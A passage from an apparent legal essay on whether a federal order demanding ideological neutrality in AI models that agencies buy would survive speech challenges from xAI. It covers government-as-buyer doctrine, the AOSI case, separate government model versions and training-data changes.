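The order concerns outputs, but a developer can change outputs by changing data. Adding the sentence about a female engineer might reduce a hiring disparity and so help an employer under Title VII. A federal buyer could call the same addition a manipulation of sexual representation. The developer could answer that it was correcting an error and had no ideological aim. That answer would be more convincing if the developer had kept test results from before and after the change.

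xAI's speech argument is much weaker against this order than against a state law, because the government is choosing what to buy. A city that commissions a guidebook can insist on a neutral tone without censoring the author. The government may not, however, use its money to control what a company says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The rule governed what the groups professed as organisations, not only how they spent the money.

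The order applies to the models that agencies buy, so a vendor can sell them one version and the public another. xAI already has Grok for Government and has announced a separate family of models for defence work. Giving each version different instructions or fine-tuning would cost fairly little, but pretraining a second model would cost far more. A vendor that thought its pretraining data was the problem might therefore change the data for both versions. A court would probably not treat that change as compelled speech, because the vendor would be making it to save money. A vendor would have a better claim if an agency cancelled its contract because of what its public chatbot said, since the Supreme Court has protected contractors from retaliation for their speech.

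If Congress imposed the same neutrality rule on every model sold in the United States, the government would no longer be acting as a buyer. xAI's viewpoint argument would apply better than it did in Colorado, because the order names the ideas it disfavours, while Colorado's act was mainly about who gets a job or a loan.
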